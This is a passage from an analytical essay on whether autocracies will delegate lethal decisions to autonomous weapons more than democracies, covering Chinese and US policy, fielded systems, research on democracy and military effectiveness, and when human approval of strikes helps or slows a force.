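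Other PLA authors in Kania's survey want to combine human and machine intelligence and keep people in overall command. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers doubted that the PLA had good enough data and networks, and worried about relying on AI systems that commanders had no good reason to trust. Journal articles are an imperfect guide to policy, because officers write some of them to get promoted or attract funding, and outsiders don't know which ones the leadership reads.

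The Communist Party has its own reasons to be cautious about automation. The PLA is the Party's army, and political officers share authority with commanders at every level. If a machine acts without orders, the Party loses control of it along with the commander. In November 2024 Xi Jinping joined President Biden in affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only nuclear weapons, and neither side can verify the other's compliance, but it does not suggest that Xi is eager to hand his most important decision to a machine.

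The PLA also complains that its officers lack competence, which would be a different motive for automation from fear of disloyalty. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has drawn attention to the phrase "five incapables", which the Chinese military press uses for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superior's intention, make an operational decision, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. An army with such commanders might well want software to help them. But better training would also help, and the PLA has put a lot of effort into more realistic exercises.

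### China's definition at the UN, and its weapons

China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018 that it favoured a ban on their use, though not on their development. But it defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would affect almost nothing. Under the definition in its working paper, a weapon counts as autonomous only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expect.

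The Phalanx falls outside this definition because its crew can switch it off, and the Harpy does because it does not learn. An army would also have little use for a weapon that it couldn't stop and that killed indiscriminately. In 2022 China explicitly distinguished "unacceptable" weapons with these features from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control. It did not define how much control is enough. On the day of the 2018 statement, as Kania noted at the time, the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

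The Chinese weapon that can most clearly be called fully automated is the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that China bought from Israel, a democracy, in the 1990s. China later displayed a very similar drone of its own, the ASN-301.

Evidence about newer systems comes mostly from parades, patents and state television. Beijing's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. A Reuters investigation the following month described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and can drive itself on support missions. In January 2026, state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled about 200 drones. These reports are good evidence that China wants fewer operators per machine, but they don't establish that anyone has authorized the machines to kill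 unsupervised. A swarm with one human controller is also close to what Work himself wanted for the United States.

### What the American directive requires

American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who use them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American delegation told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

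Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The January 2023 text contains no such rule, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve an autonomous weapon.

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a small drone that searches an area for a certain model of enemy tank, compares what it sees with stored images and attacks when it finds a match. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to be a specific target group, so this drone counts as autonomous.

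The tank-hunting drone then has to pass two senior reviews. Three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also want a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing.

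Before the military fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research among the reviewers, who now look at results instead of plans. They must establish that trained operators understand the drone, that tests have included the enemy's likely countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning.

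Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. The exclusion for mines is large in principle, since the American navy's CAPTOR, in service from 1979, was a mine that detected submarines by sound and fired a homing torpedo at them. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

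These rules are meant to make autonomous weapons reliable and lawful, and the Pentagon promises no more than that. It defines minimising failures as keeping risk to an acceptable level, not as making a weapon safe by never letting it attack anything. When the 2023 version appeared, experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it would encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead.

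The directive governs which weapons the United States develops and fields. Separate rules on the use of force govern whether a person decides on a particular attack, as Horowitz explained to Schneider. American commanders can therefore require human approval to use a weapon even when the directive does not.

### What the Pentagon has changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the details of the 2023 procedure may already have changed. Before the September deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to go to war.

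*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed rules emphasising human judgment and responsibility, but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Like the directive, it does not specify what human judgment would involve.

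The Pentagon's own priority is speed. A September 2026 memorandum gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, with a target of October 2027 for a first working version (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither measure settles who approves an attack, but a government that followed Work's prediction closely would not be in such a hurry to build the machines.

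### Sentry guns and ship defences

One of the best-known weapons in this debate is South Korea's SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount with cameras that detect people. Samsung Techwin presented it in 2006, and the army later tested it on the border with North Korea. According to press reports, it had an automatic mode, but the army has maintained that a soldier decides whether it fires.

A second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is a more informative example. An engineer at its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but all the customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password and give permission to shoot. The buyers included the United Arab Emirates, which, according to the BBC, used the gun at air bases and the royal palace in Abu Dhabi.

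A ruler worried about his own soldiers should be most eager to replace them at his palace. Here an authoritarian government bought the robot but kept a human in the loop, which fits a ruler who wants fewer armed men around him but trusts software no more than he trusts them. This is one case, and the evidence is a company's description of its customers, but it comes closer to testing Work's first link than anything in the Soviet record.

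Regimes seem to differ less in their use of automated defensive weapons. Horowitz counts roughly 40 militaries with autonomous weapons, and most of the familiar examples shoot down missiles. The navies of Japan, Britain and Australia use the Phalanx, as do those of Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Patriot batteries protect Germany and several Gulf monarchies. The Soviet Union had automatic ship guns, and in the early 1980s it fitted some tanks with Drozd, which fired at incoming rockets without waiting for the crew. Israel and later the United States adopted a comparable system called Trophy.

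Democracies have also automated offensive weapons. Israel's Harpy drone has been in service since the early 1990s. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former official who worked on the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, describes an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the 1980s. It could fly to an area, search for a Soviet ship and attack what it found. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s without having fired it in combat.

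The United States appears more restrained today. Just Security knows of no report that it has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly said that it has not. According to the site, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company advertises it with a human on the loop, and its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

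### The states side by side

Stated policy does not divide neatly by regime type either. At the UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter summarising reports by Reuters and other news organisations, also lists South Korea and Turkey among the arms producers that preferred a non-binding agreement.

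The table lists the most autonomous system each state is publicly known or credibly alleged to have fielded. The last column rates the evidence for that system.

| State | Regime | Stated rule | Most autonomous fielded system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | "Appropriate" human judgment; senior review of most new autonomous weapons | Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode | High for these; lower that nothing goes further |
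| Israel | Democracy | Existing law of war is enough | Harpy | High |
| South Korea | Democracy | Soldiers approve fire from sentry guns | Harpy, bought from Israel | Medium |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Human control, in a form each state chooses | V2U drone | Low; the claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence |
| China | Closed autocracy | Ban only weapons with all five features | Harpy and similar Chinese drones | Medium |
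| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | Prefers non-binding rules | Kargu-2 drone | Low; the maker disputes it |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | "Automatic" nuclear strike if its command is under attack | Unknown | Very low |

The Turkish entry comes from a 2021 UN report on the civil war in Libya, which described Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer insists that a person carries out every precision strike, and analysts still disagree about what happened.

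Seven states, two of them with disputed evidence, are too few for a meaningful correlation. But the states near the top of any ranking by autonomy have a dangerous neighbour and either a capable arms industry or the money to buy from one, and a better dataset might show the same pattern. Israel and South Korea are democracies with both a dangerous neighbour and a capable arms industry. If regime type mattered as much as Work thought, China should by now have fielded offensive weapons that are clearly more independent than those Israel had thirty years ago, and there is no good public evidence that it has.

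This evidence favours the sceptics over Work. It gives little support to the reverse claim, that democracies delegate more because they trust more, since the need to destroy enemy air defences is a simpler explanation for Israel's Harpy. Nuclear command fits Work's view best, but even there the Soviet Union kept the crew.

Autocracies also differ greatly from one another, and two rulers who distrust their subjects equally may still automate to very different degrees. *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019) describes China as building a digital system to control its population, and Russia as relying more on less visible and often non-technical means. In a preface to the book, the historian Lawrence Freedman judged that Russia lacked both the capacity and the political structures to follow China's example.

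### What secrecy hides

An analyst can use a photograph of a drone, or even its wreckage, to identify its sensors and processors, but usually not to determine whether its operator had to press a button before it struck. That depends on software and orders, which armies keep secret.

The United States publishes its procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons but not the results. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore doesn't know how many weapons have entered the process or how many have failed it. Neither China nor Russia has published a comparable procedure, so the absence of reports about secret autonomous weapons is weaker evidence that none exist there than it is in the United States, where journalists and members of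 Congress have some chance of finding a secret programme.

It is also hard to know which way secrecy distorts the comparison. An authoritarian government might conceal a weapon that would embarrass it in Geneva. It might equally exaggerate its robots' abilities in order to frighten its neighbours, as the gap between Gerasimov's remarks and the Uran-9's performance suggests. Ukraine has reason to portray Russian drones as advanced when it asks its allies for help, and American officials have reason to portray China the same way when they ask Congress for money.

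The most useful evidence would compare how democracies and autocracies use the same weapon. Japanese and Saudi warships both carry the Phalanx, but neither navy publishes records of how often it switches the system to automatic or who gives the order. Such records would isolate the effect of the regime much better than comparing a Chinese drone with an American one.

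## Have armies that trust their soldiers fought better?

Armies whose rulers trust them have generally fought better than armies whose rulers fear them, but democracy is a poor predictor of that trust. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether democracies are better at war. The argument matters here because Work largely assumed that people who grow up in a democracy make better fighters.

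### Democracies usually win the wars they start

Reiter and Stam (2002) make the fullest case for democracies in *Democracies at War*. They found that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars with other states since 1815, and had done best in the wars they started. Their figures count each country's part in a war as one case and omit draws.

| Regime | Won when it started the war | Won when others attacked it |
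|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% (14 of 15) | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Mixed regime | 58% (21 of 36) | 40% (18 of 45) |
| Dictatorship | 60% (21 of 35) | 34% (16 of 47) |

Reiter and Stam argued that democracies win wars partly because societies that value the individual produce troops and junior leaders who take more initiative in battle. They also thought that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, since voters are likely to remove a leader who starts a war and loses it. Elected leaders also get better advice, according to *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010). A free press exposes bad plans, and generals who owe their posts to merit can tell a president that an attack will fail. Reiter and Stam rejected the idea that democracies win because they are richer or because other democracies come to their rescue.

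Only the argument about soldiers supports Work. A government can build a good record with mediocre troops by picking weak opponents, but that skill won't help much when a strong rival attacks first. Democracies also did well when others attacked them, but this doesn't prove that their soldiers were better. As Biddle and Long note in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, a state under attack can choose to make concessions instead of fighting. Democracies may be quicker to concede when they expect to lose.

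### Fair fights and draws

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that most of these wars can't show whether regime type affects who wins. Using updated data, he confirmed that the more democratic side had won 36 of 51 wars, or 71 percent. He then excluded 54 of the full list of 75 wars as unfair tests. In some, one side had more than twice the other's strength on two out of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population. In others, an autocratic ally supplied most of the winning side's strength, or one side had far more at stake. The more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21 wars and lost 9.

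The data set that began this debate treats the Second World War, for example, as one war that the democracies won. Desch split it into three. In 1940 Germany beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although the two sides were about equally strong. The Soviet Union then did the most to defeat Germany, inflicting about 75 percent of its casualties. In the war against Japan, the Allies produced 13 times as much iron and steel as Japan did. On this reading, the democracies lost the only one of the three wars in which the sides were evenly matched.

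Reiter and Stam replied that Desch had skewed his results by discarding so many cases, according to the summary of the debate that accompanies Desch's follow-up, also called *Democracy and Victory* (2003). Desch's own figures support their objection. In a simple statistical model of 197 cases, the estimated effect of democracy on winning was 0.036, with a standard error of 0.014. When Desch corrected some entries and kept only fair fights between clearly democratic states and others, he had 34 cases. The estimate was still 0.036, but with so few cases the standard error rose to 0.031, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

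Desch is more persuasive on where the victories come from. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic states, and 75 percent of those states' wins. All three may have won for reasons other than democracy. Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648. It was not a democracy for most of that time, but it was rich, had allies and was hard to invade. Israel fought very well in 1948 and 1967, when it believed its survival was at stake, and much worse in Lebanon in 1982. It was a democracy in all three wars, so democracy can't explain the difference.

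The democratic advantage also stopped being statistically significant when Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, counted draws as a possible outcome. One draw missing from the earlier analysis was Vietnam. Downes argued that Lyndon Johnson's officials knew in 1965 that escalation was likely to lead to a long and costly stalemate, and that Johnson went ahead partly because he feared that withdrawal would wreck his domestic programme. On this account, Johnson was nearly the opposite of the careful democratic leader in Reiter and Stam's theory.

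Reiter called Vietnam an exception and said that his theory also allows for leaders who start a war because it is popular. This makes the theory harder to refute, since a democracy that starts a foolish war with public support no longer counts against it. He and Stam counted as the winner whichever side had better achieved its military aims by the end of the war, and he defended this rule more convincingly. Critics who downgrade Israel's victories because they brought few lasting benefits must also downgrade Germany's conquests of Belgium and Norway, which would reduce the number of autocratic victories too.

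The finding that democracies win most of the wars they start holds up reasonably well despite these disputes. If Lebanon counts as a draw, as Desch thinks it should, and Vietnam is added as another, democracies won 13 of the 16 wars they started, or 81 percent, still well above the rate for dictatorships. But the finding rests on few cases and doesn't establish that democracies have better soldiers.

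### Education, coups and culture

Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long studied battles rather than wars because a determined state can win a war with a poor army. They started with 381 battles fought since 1900 and had complete data for 223. For each battle, they divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's, then examined what raised or lowered the logarithm of that ratio. A negative number in the table means that more democratic attackers suffered fewer casualties for each one they inflicted.

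| What the model takes into account | Effect of democracy on the attacker's losses | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, troop numbers and weapons | −0.224 | 4% |
| The same, plus education, coups and culture | +0.362 | 42% |
| The same, without culture | −0.107 (not significant) | 8% |

If the logarithms are natural, the top row means that an attacker with all of the two sides' combined democracy score suffers about 20 percent fewer casualties per defender than an attacker with none. Once Biddle and Long add education, coups and culture, the first attacker suffers about 44 percent more than the second. They concluded that democracies had fought well because democracies tended to have better-educated populations, calmer relations between governments and generals, and Western cultures.

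Biddle and Long's claim that democracy harms military performance is the weakest part of their study, because it depends on how they measured culture. They used each country's main religion, and their two most influential pairings of religions are mostly the United States against Japan and North Korea, and Israel against its Arab enemies. They warn that something other than culture may set these countries apart. One possibility is economic development, since the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987.

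The result about coups holds up better. An attacker that had suffered more coups than the defender in the five years before the war lost about 49 percent more soldiers per enemy casualty, or 70 percent more if the model leaves culture out. Education and democracy both stop being significant without culture. Coups are also the study's closest measure of what Work was talking about, the trust between a ruler and his army.

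Biddle and Long still describe the question of democratic effectiveness as "unresolved". Democracy may make armies more effective by producing good schools and loyal generals, or wealth and social peace may produce both democracy and good armies, in which case democracy isn't the cause.

The battle data may also be unreliable. When US Army historians checked 159 entries in an early version of the database, they found 67 percent of them wrong, and the army had it revised twice. Biddle and Long point out that random errors would hide real effects more often than create false ones. But Reiter and Stam's evidence on soldiers' initiative, which comes from the same database, consists of scores that military analysts gave each side after the battle. An analyst who knows who won may well give the winner a higher score.

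### Armies that their rulers fear

Coups are a crude measure of distrust, because a ruler who successfully weakens his army may never face one. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge instead compared how four states promoted officers, trained units, divided authority and allowed information to travel: Iraq and Iran in their war of 1980–88, and North and South Vietnam. None was a liberal democracy, so differences between democracy and dictatorship can't explain why some of them fought so much better than others.

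Saddam Hussein began his war with Iran by promoting officers for loyalty and making commanders wait for Baghdad's permission. His army was better equipped than Iran's but fought badly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he feared defeat more than a coup. He remained as much a dictator as before, but he let the Republican Guard and some regular units promote on ability, rehearse their attacks and give commanders more freedom. In April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days. Iraq also had far more tanks and used chemical weapons, so better command was only part of the reason it won there.

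Iran's new government purged the shah's officers and built up the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight to the regular army. The two forces often failed to work together.

North Vietnam was a one-party state whose leaders had little fear of a coup. It trained its troops hard and let its officers command them. In the South, President Ngo Dinh Diem picked officers for loyalty and discouraged them from taking casualties. At Ap Bac in 1963, his forces had helicopters, armoured vehicles and about four times as many men as the enemy, but still let some 350 guerrillas escape. Yet the South's 1st Division, under a capable general, fought well at Hue in 1968. Trust can evidently vary between divisions of one army, and a single score for the whole country will not show that variation.

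Elected leaders can damage an army in the same way. Before India's war with China in 1962, Prime Minister Nehru and his defence minister favoured B. M. Kaul, a well-connected general with little combat experience, and then put him in charge of the threatened eastern sector. India lost badly, and the war is one of the few fair fights on Desch's list that a clear democracy lost.

Talmadge and Vipin Narang later tested the general argument on a larger set of wars. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, they found that armies with a larger role in internal affairs were more likely to lose. Here too the cause is uncertain, since weak states may both need their armies at home and lose wars abroad. Talmadge's comparison of Iraq before and after 1986 is better evidence because it follows one country through a change of policy.

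### Armies that treat some soldiers as second-class

Jason Lyall, in *Divided Armies* (2020), measured trust from below. He collected data on 250 conventional wars since 1800 and asked how each state had treated the ethnic groups in its army before the fighting began. A group scores 0 if the state treats it as full members of the nation, 0.5 if the state discriminates against it, and 1 if the state represses it violently. Lyall multiplies each group's score by its share of the army and adds up the results:

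military inequality = sum of (share of the army × treatment score)

Suppose 60 percent of an army's soldiers come from the favoured group, 20 percent from a group that suffers discrimination and 20 percent from a repressed one. Its inequality is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.3.

Lyall found that more unequal armies tended to suffer worse casualty ratios and more mass desertion and defection. They were also more likely to post troops behind their own lines to shoot soldiers who fled. Their commanders often knew which soldiers had reason to leave, and avoided complicated manoeuvres that would have given those soldiers a chance to do so.

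This measure doesn't follow regime type either. The United States fought both world wars with a segregated army that sent most of its Black soldiers to labour and supply units. An autocracy with a uniform population, or one that treats its minorities fairly, can score close to zero. Unequal armies can also win if they are large enough. The Red Army used blocking units against its own men in the Second World War, yet did more than any other army to defeat Germany.

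Together, these studies suggest that trust matters more than Work's critics might expect and that democracy matters less than he expected. The authoritarian rival he had in mind could fight as North Vietnam did or as Iraq did in 1981, and its type of government alone isn't enough to predict which.

### Which kind of army does China have?

China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders rely heavily on what it writes about itself. The complaint about commanders' "five incapables" is one of several self-critical slogans. Another, the "two inabilities", means that the army is not yet good enough at fighting a modern war and its officers are not good enough at commanding one. Military newspapers also warn of "peace disease", the slackness of troops who don't expect to fight.

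Three questions known as the "three whethers" are more revealing about trust. They are whether the army can uphold the Party's absolute leadership, whether it can win, and whether its commanders are up to the job. The loyalty question comes first. Blasko, who has collected many of these phrases, takes them as signs of real doubt among the leadership. They also push officers to train harder, and an army that criticises itself in print is at least not hiding every weakness. Saddam's officers in 1981 could hardly have published similar criticism.

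Recent purges suggest the opposite. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party said it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry said it was investigating Zhang Youxia, another vice-chairman and one of the few serving Chinese generals who had seen combat. The army's newspaper accused him of undermining the system that gives Xi Jinping, as chairman, the final say.

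Xi clearly didn't trust these men. It is harder to tell whether he distrusts the officer corps as a whole, since corruption in the army is real and a ruler who feared an imminent coup might not dare to arrest so many generals. By Talmadge's criteria, China looks mixed. Its units train more realistically than they used to, which a ruler mainly afraid of his army would discourage. But political officers share command, and the purges give every general a reason to withhold bad news.

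Authoritarian armies can also learn from each other. In *The West's Intellectual Deficit in Modern War* (2025), Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, describes a community in which Russia, Iran, China and North Korea exchange lessons from recent fighting. He says it is unclear how much China learns directly from its partners and how much by watching. Even so, it would be rash to assume that only democracies adapt.

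### Can democracies keep the advantage when machines fight?

All of this evidence comes from wars fought by people. A 2023 proposal for a "democratic offset", adapted from the Third Offset Strategy, starts from the fear that machines will cancel whatever advantage democracies have had. Since the French Revolution, popular governments have been able to raise huge armies of citizens who believed in the cause. A dictator who could field an army of machines that always follow orders would no longer be weakened by his subjects' lack of enthusiasm.

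The proposed remedy is to bring democratic habits into how military AI is designed and used. Developers would have to build at least one alternative way of representing the same data, and people with different backgrounds would challenge each version. This should expose mistakes that a closed group would miss. A well-known but probably embellished story from the Second World War gives an example. Officers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, until the mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not returned. Under the proposal, soldiers should also understand a system well enough to question its advice and disobey unlawful orders.

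Citizens could also take part directly by analysing satellite pictures and social media, flying civilian drones, and running parts of their city's infrastructure independently, so that an invader could not take the whole city by capturing one control room. This is modelled on Gene Sharp's idea of civilian-based defence, in which a population trained in non-cooperation makes a country too troublesome to occupy.

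The argument about design is plausible but largely untested. Its evidence that diverse groups perform better comes mostly from research on work teams and management. A dictator, too, can hire competing teams of engineers, but he will have more trouble getting them to admit that a favourite project has failed. The older evidence on coup-proofing gives the argument some support on this point. But the advantage would then depend on whether people can report bad news safely, and Talmadge's cases suggest that this varies a good deal among autocracies.

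Two of the proposal's examples work against it. One is a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that China's limits on speech would have made OpenAI's approach to building a chatbot impossible there. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since built very capable chatbots that avoid certain political subjects. The other is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. He is a good example of a person overruling a machine, but he served an authoritarian state.

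Citizen participation has more evidence behind it, since Ukrainian volunteers have done much of what the proposal describes. But these are people, often helping because the state was short of resources, and their usefulness doesn't show that a democracy's automated forces would be better than a dictatorship's. The self-defending city remains hypothetical. Sharp's method also works by withholding cooperation an occupier needs, and an occupier with enough machines may need less of it. Civilians who join the fighting can also lose their legal protection from attack.

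Automation could even help the worst armies most. If coup-proofing has left a dictator with timid officers and unwilling troops, a drone that fights equally well for anybody would help him more than it would help a democracy with good soldiers. He would benefit less if his army's failures come from headquarters, where loyalists make the plans and nobody reports mistakes, because the drones would be following the same bad orders.

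Iraq's experience in 1991 suggests that a centralised force fights poorly once its headquarters is hit. French companies had built Iraq a computerised air-defence network called KARI, which linked radars, missiles and fighters to a central command in Baghdad. American-led forces struck its command centres at the start of the Gulf War, and the surviving batteries achieved little on their own. The attackers were so much stronger that a better-run network would probably have lost too. Still, Iraq had kept its habit of centralised command after buying the network.

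Automation may also make democracies less careful about choosing their wars, and that care is the advantage for which Reiter and Stam have the best evidence. Elected leaders are careful because voters punish them for soldiers' deaths and for defeat. When machines do the fighting, fewer of a country's own soldiers die in a failed attack, and the government may be able to hide it. Reiter and Stam found that democracies acting in secret, without public consent, behave more like other states and embark on doomed ventures.

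## When does human approval help a force win, and when does it slow it down?

Human approval helps a force when there are few enough targets for someone to check each one, and when the right decision depends on things the machine has no data about. It slows a force down when many targets arrive at once and everyone already agrees on what to do about them. Approval only helps if the person checks, because someone who accepts the machine's output out of habit (automation bias) delays the decision without applying any judgement to it.

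### Prediction and judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War*, by an economist and a political scientist (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), splits a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. *Prediction* here means filling in missing information from available data, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go next. *Judgement* means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter.

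Suppose software predicts a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is an enemy tank, and the only other possibility is a bus. Whether to fire also depends on how bad it would be to hit a bus. If a commander thinks that would be 20 times as bad as destroying a tank would be good, he should hold fire until the predicted chance of a tank is more than about 95 percent (20 ÷ 21). Better software can make the prediction more accurate, but someone still has to decide how to weigh hitting a bus against destroying a tank.

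Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase the demand for judgement. An army whose drones spot ten times as many possible targets, for example, has ten times as many decisions to make about them. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay add that war may lack both good data and clear judgement, so easier prediction could bring confusion and controversy instead of better decisions.

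The demand for judgement doesn't grow when someone can decide in advance. A ship's captain can order that anything approaching low and at twice the speed of sound be treated as hostile, and that one decision covers every missile in the attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that such rules encourage organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. Where cases vary too much for a rule, junior people have to decide more. So a ruler who wants central control should gain most from automating tasks that he can write rules for, while a force with capable junior people should have its advantage in other tasks. This supports part of Work's claim, but implies that the advantage depends on the kind of fighting.

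### Which tasks have good data and agreed aims?

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do best (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do best (strategy, command) |

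They think most fighting involves poor data and difficult judgement. Defending a ship against missiles is easier in both respects, because few other things fly like an anti-ship missile and everyone on board agrees on the aim. But even air defence can go wrong when the data are poor. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

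On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre gave an example of how software can suit one question about a person better than another. A drone sees someone in a dark alley holding an object. Given enough pictures taken in different light and from different angles, software could learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can. Whether the person is an enemy is much harder to judge, because civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

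Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, would keep people in charge of lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. But in a ruined street, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

Ramos's own experience supports his argument less than he suggests. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos understood his goal and the consequences of a mistake, but he wrongly predicted who was there. He accepts that software comparing the sensor reports might have caught the mistake.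 The case supports giving a person better information, but it doesn't show that the person's approval made the platoon safer.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem whenever AI becomes good at solving it. If software gets good at recognising the enemy's tanks, for example, the enemy can disguise them or flood the area with decoys. People are useful here because they may notice that the old data no longer apply. But enemies can also try to mislead those people, for instance by spreading disinformation.

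### What Petrov knew

The usual example of good judgement in a situation the data doesn't cover is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack. As Scharre recounted on the podcast, Petrov was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more.

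Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew that the satellites behind the warning were new and that new technology often failed. It also made no sense to him that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He later said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the flash of a launch.

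Much of what Petrov did was prediction, using knowledge the warning system lacked. A designer could have given a computer some of that knowledge, such as a rule to distrust new satellites until a radar confirms their report. But if he really thought the odds were even, he could not decide what to report from the evidence alone. He also had to consider which mistake would be worse, which is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgement.

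Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a modern language model might know enough about nuclear strategy to reason as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that it might, but questioned how reliably. Nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train such a system or can test it under real conditions. This is a good reason not to hand over the decision, although no one has tested human duty officers against a real attack either. Scharre would rather use AI to argue that an alarm is false. For example, it could remind the officer to check whether someone had loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

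Petrov's decision is only a partial guide to human approval of strikes. His job was to pass on warnings, and others would have decided whether to launch. He also had minutes to decide, far longer than a crew under missile attack gets. And he is famous because he was right, so his story doesn't show how often officers in his position would be wrong.

### When there are too many targets to check

Even a careful operator with excellent judgement can check only so many targets. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An air-defence battery has three operators, each of whom can clear four targets a minute. In an attack lasting two minutes they can clear 24, and the battery destroys 95 percent of the targets they clear. In automatic mode, software takes on every target but destroys only 80 percent. So:

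drones stopped with human approval = 0.95 × number of drones, counting no more than 24

drones stopped in automatic mode = 0.80 × number of drones

| Drones attacking | Stopped with human approval | Stopped in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| 28 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 22.8 | 32.0 |

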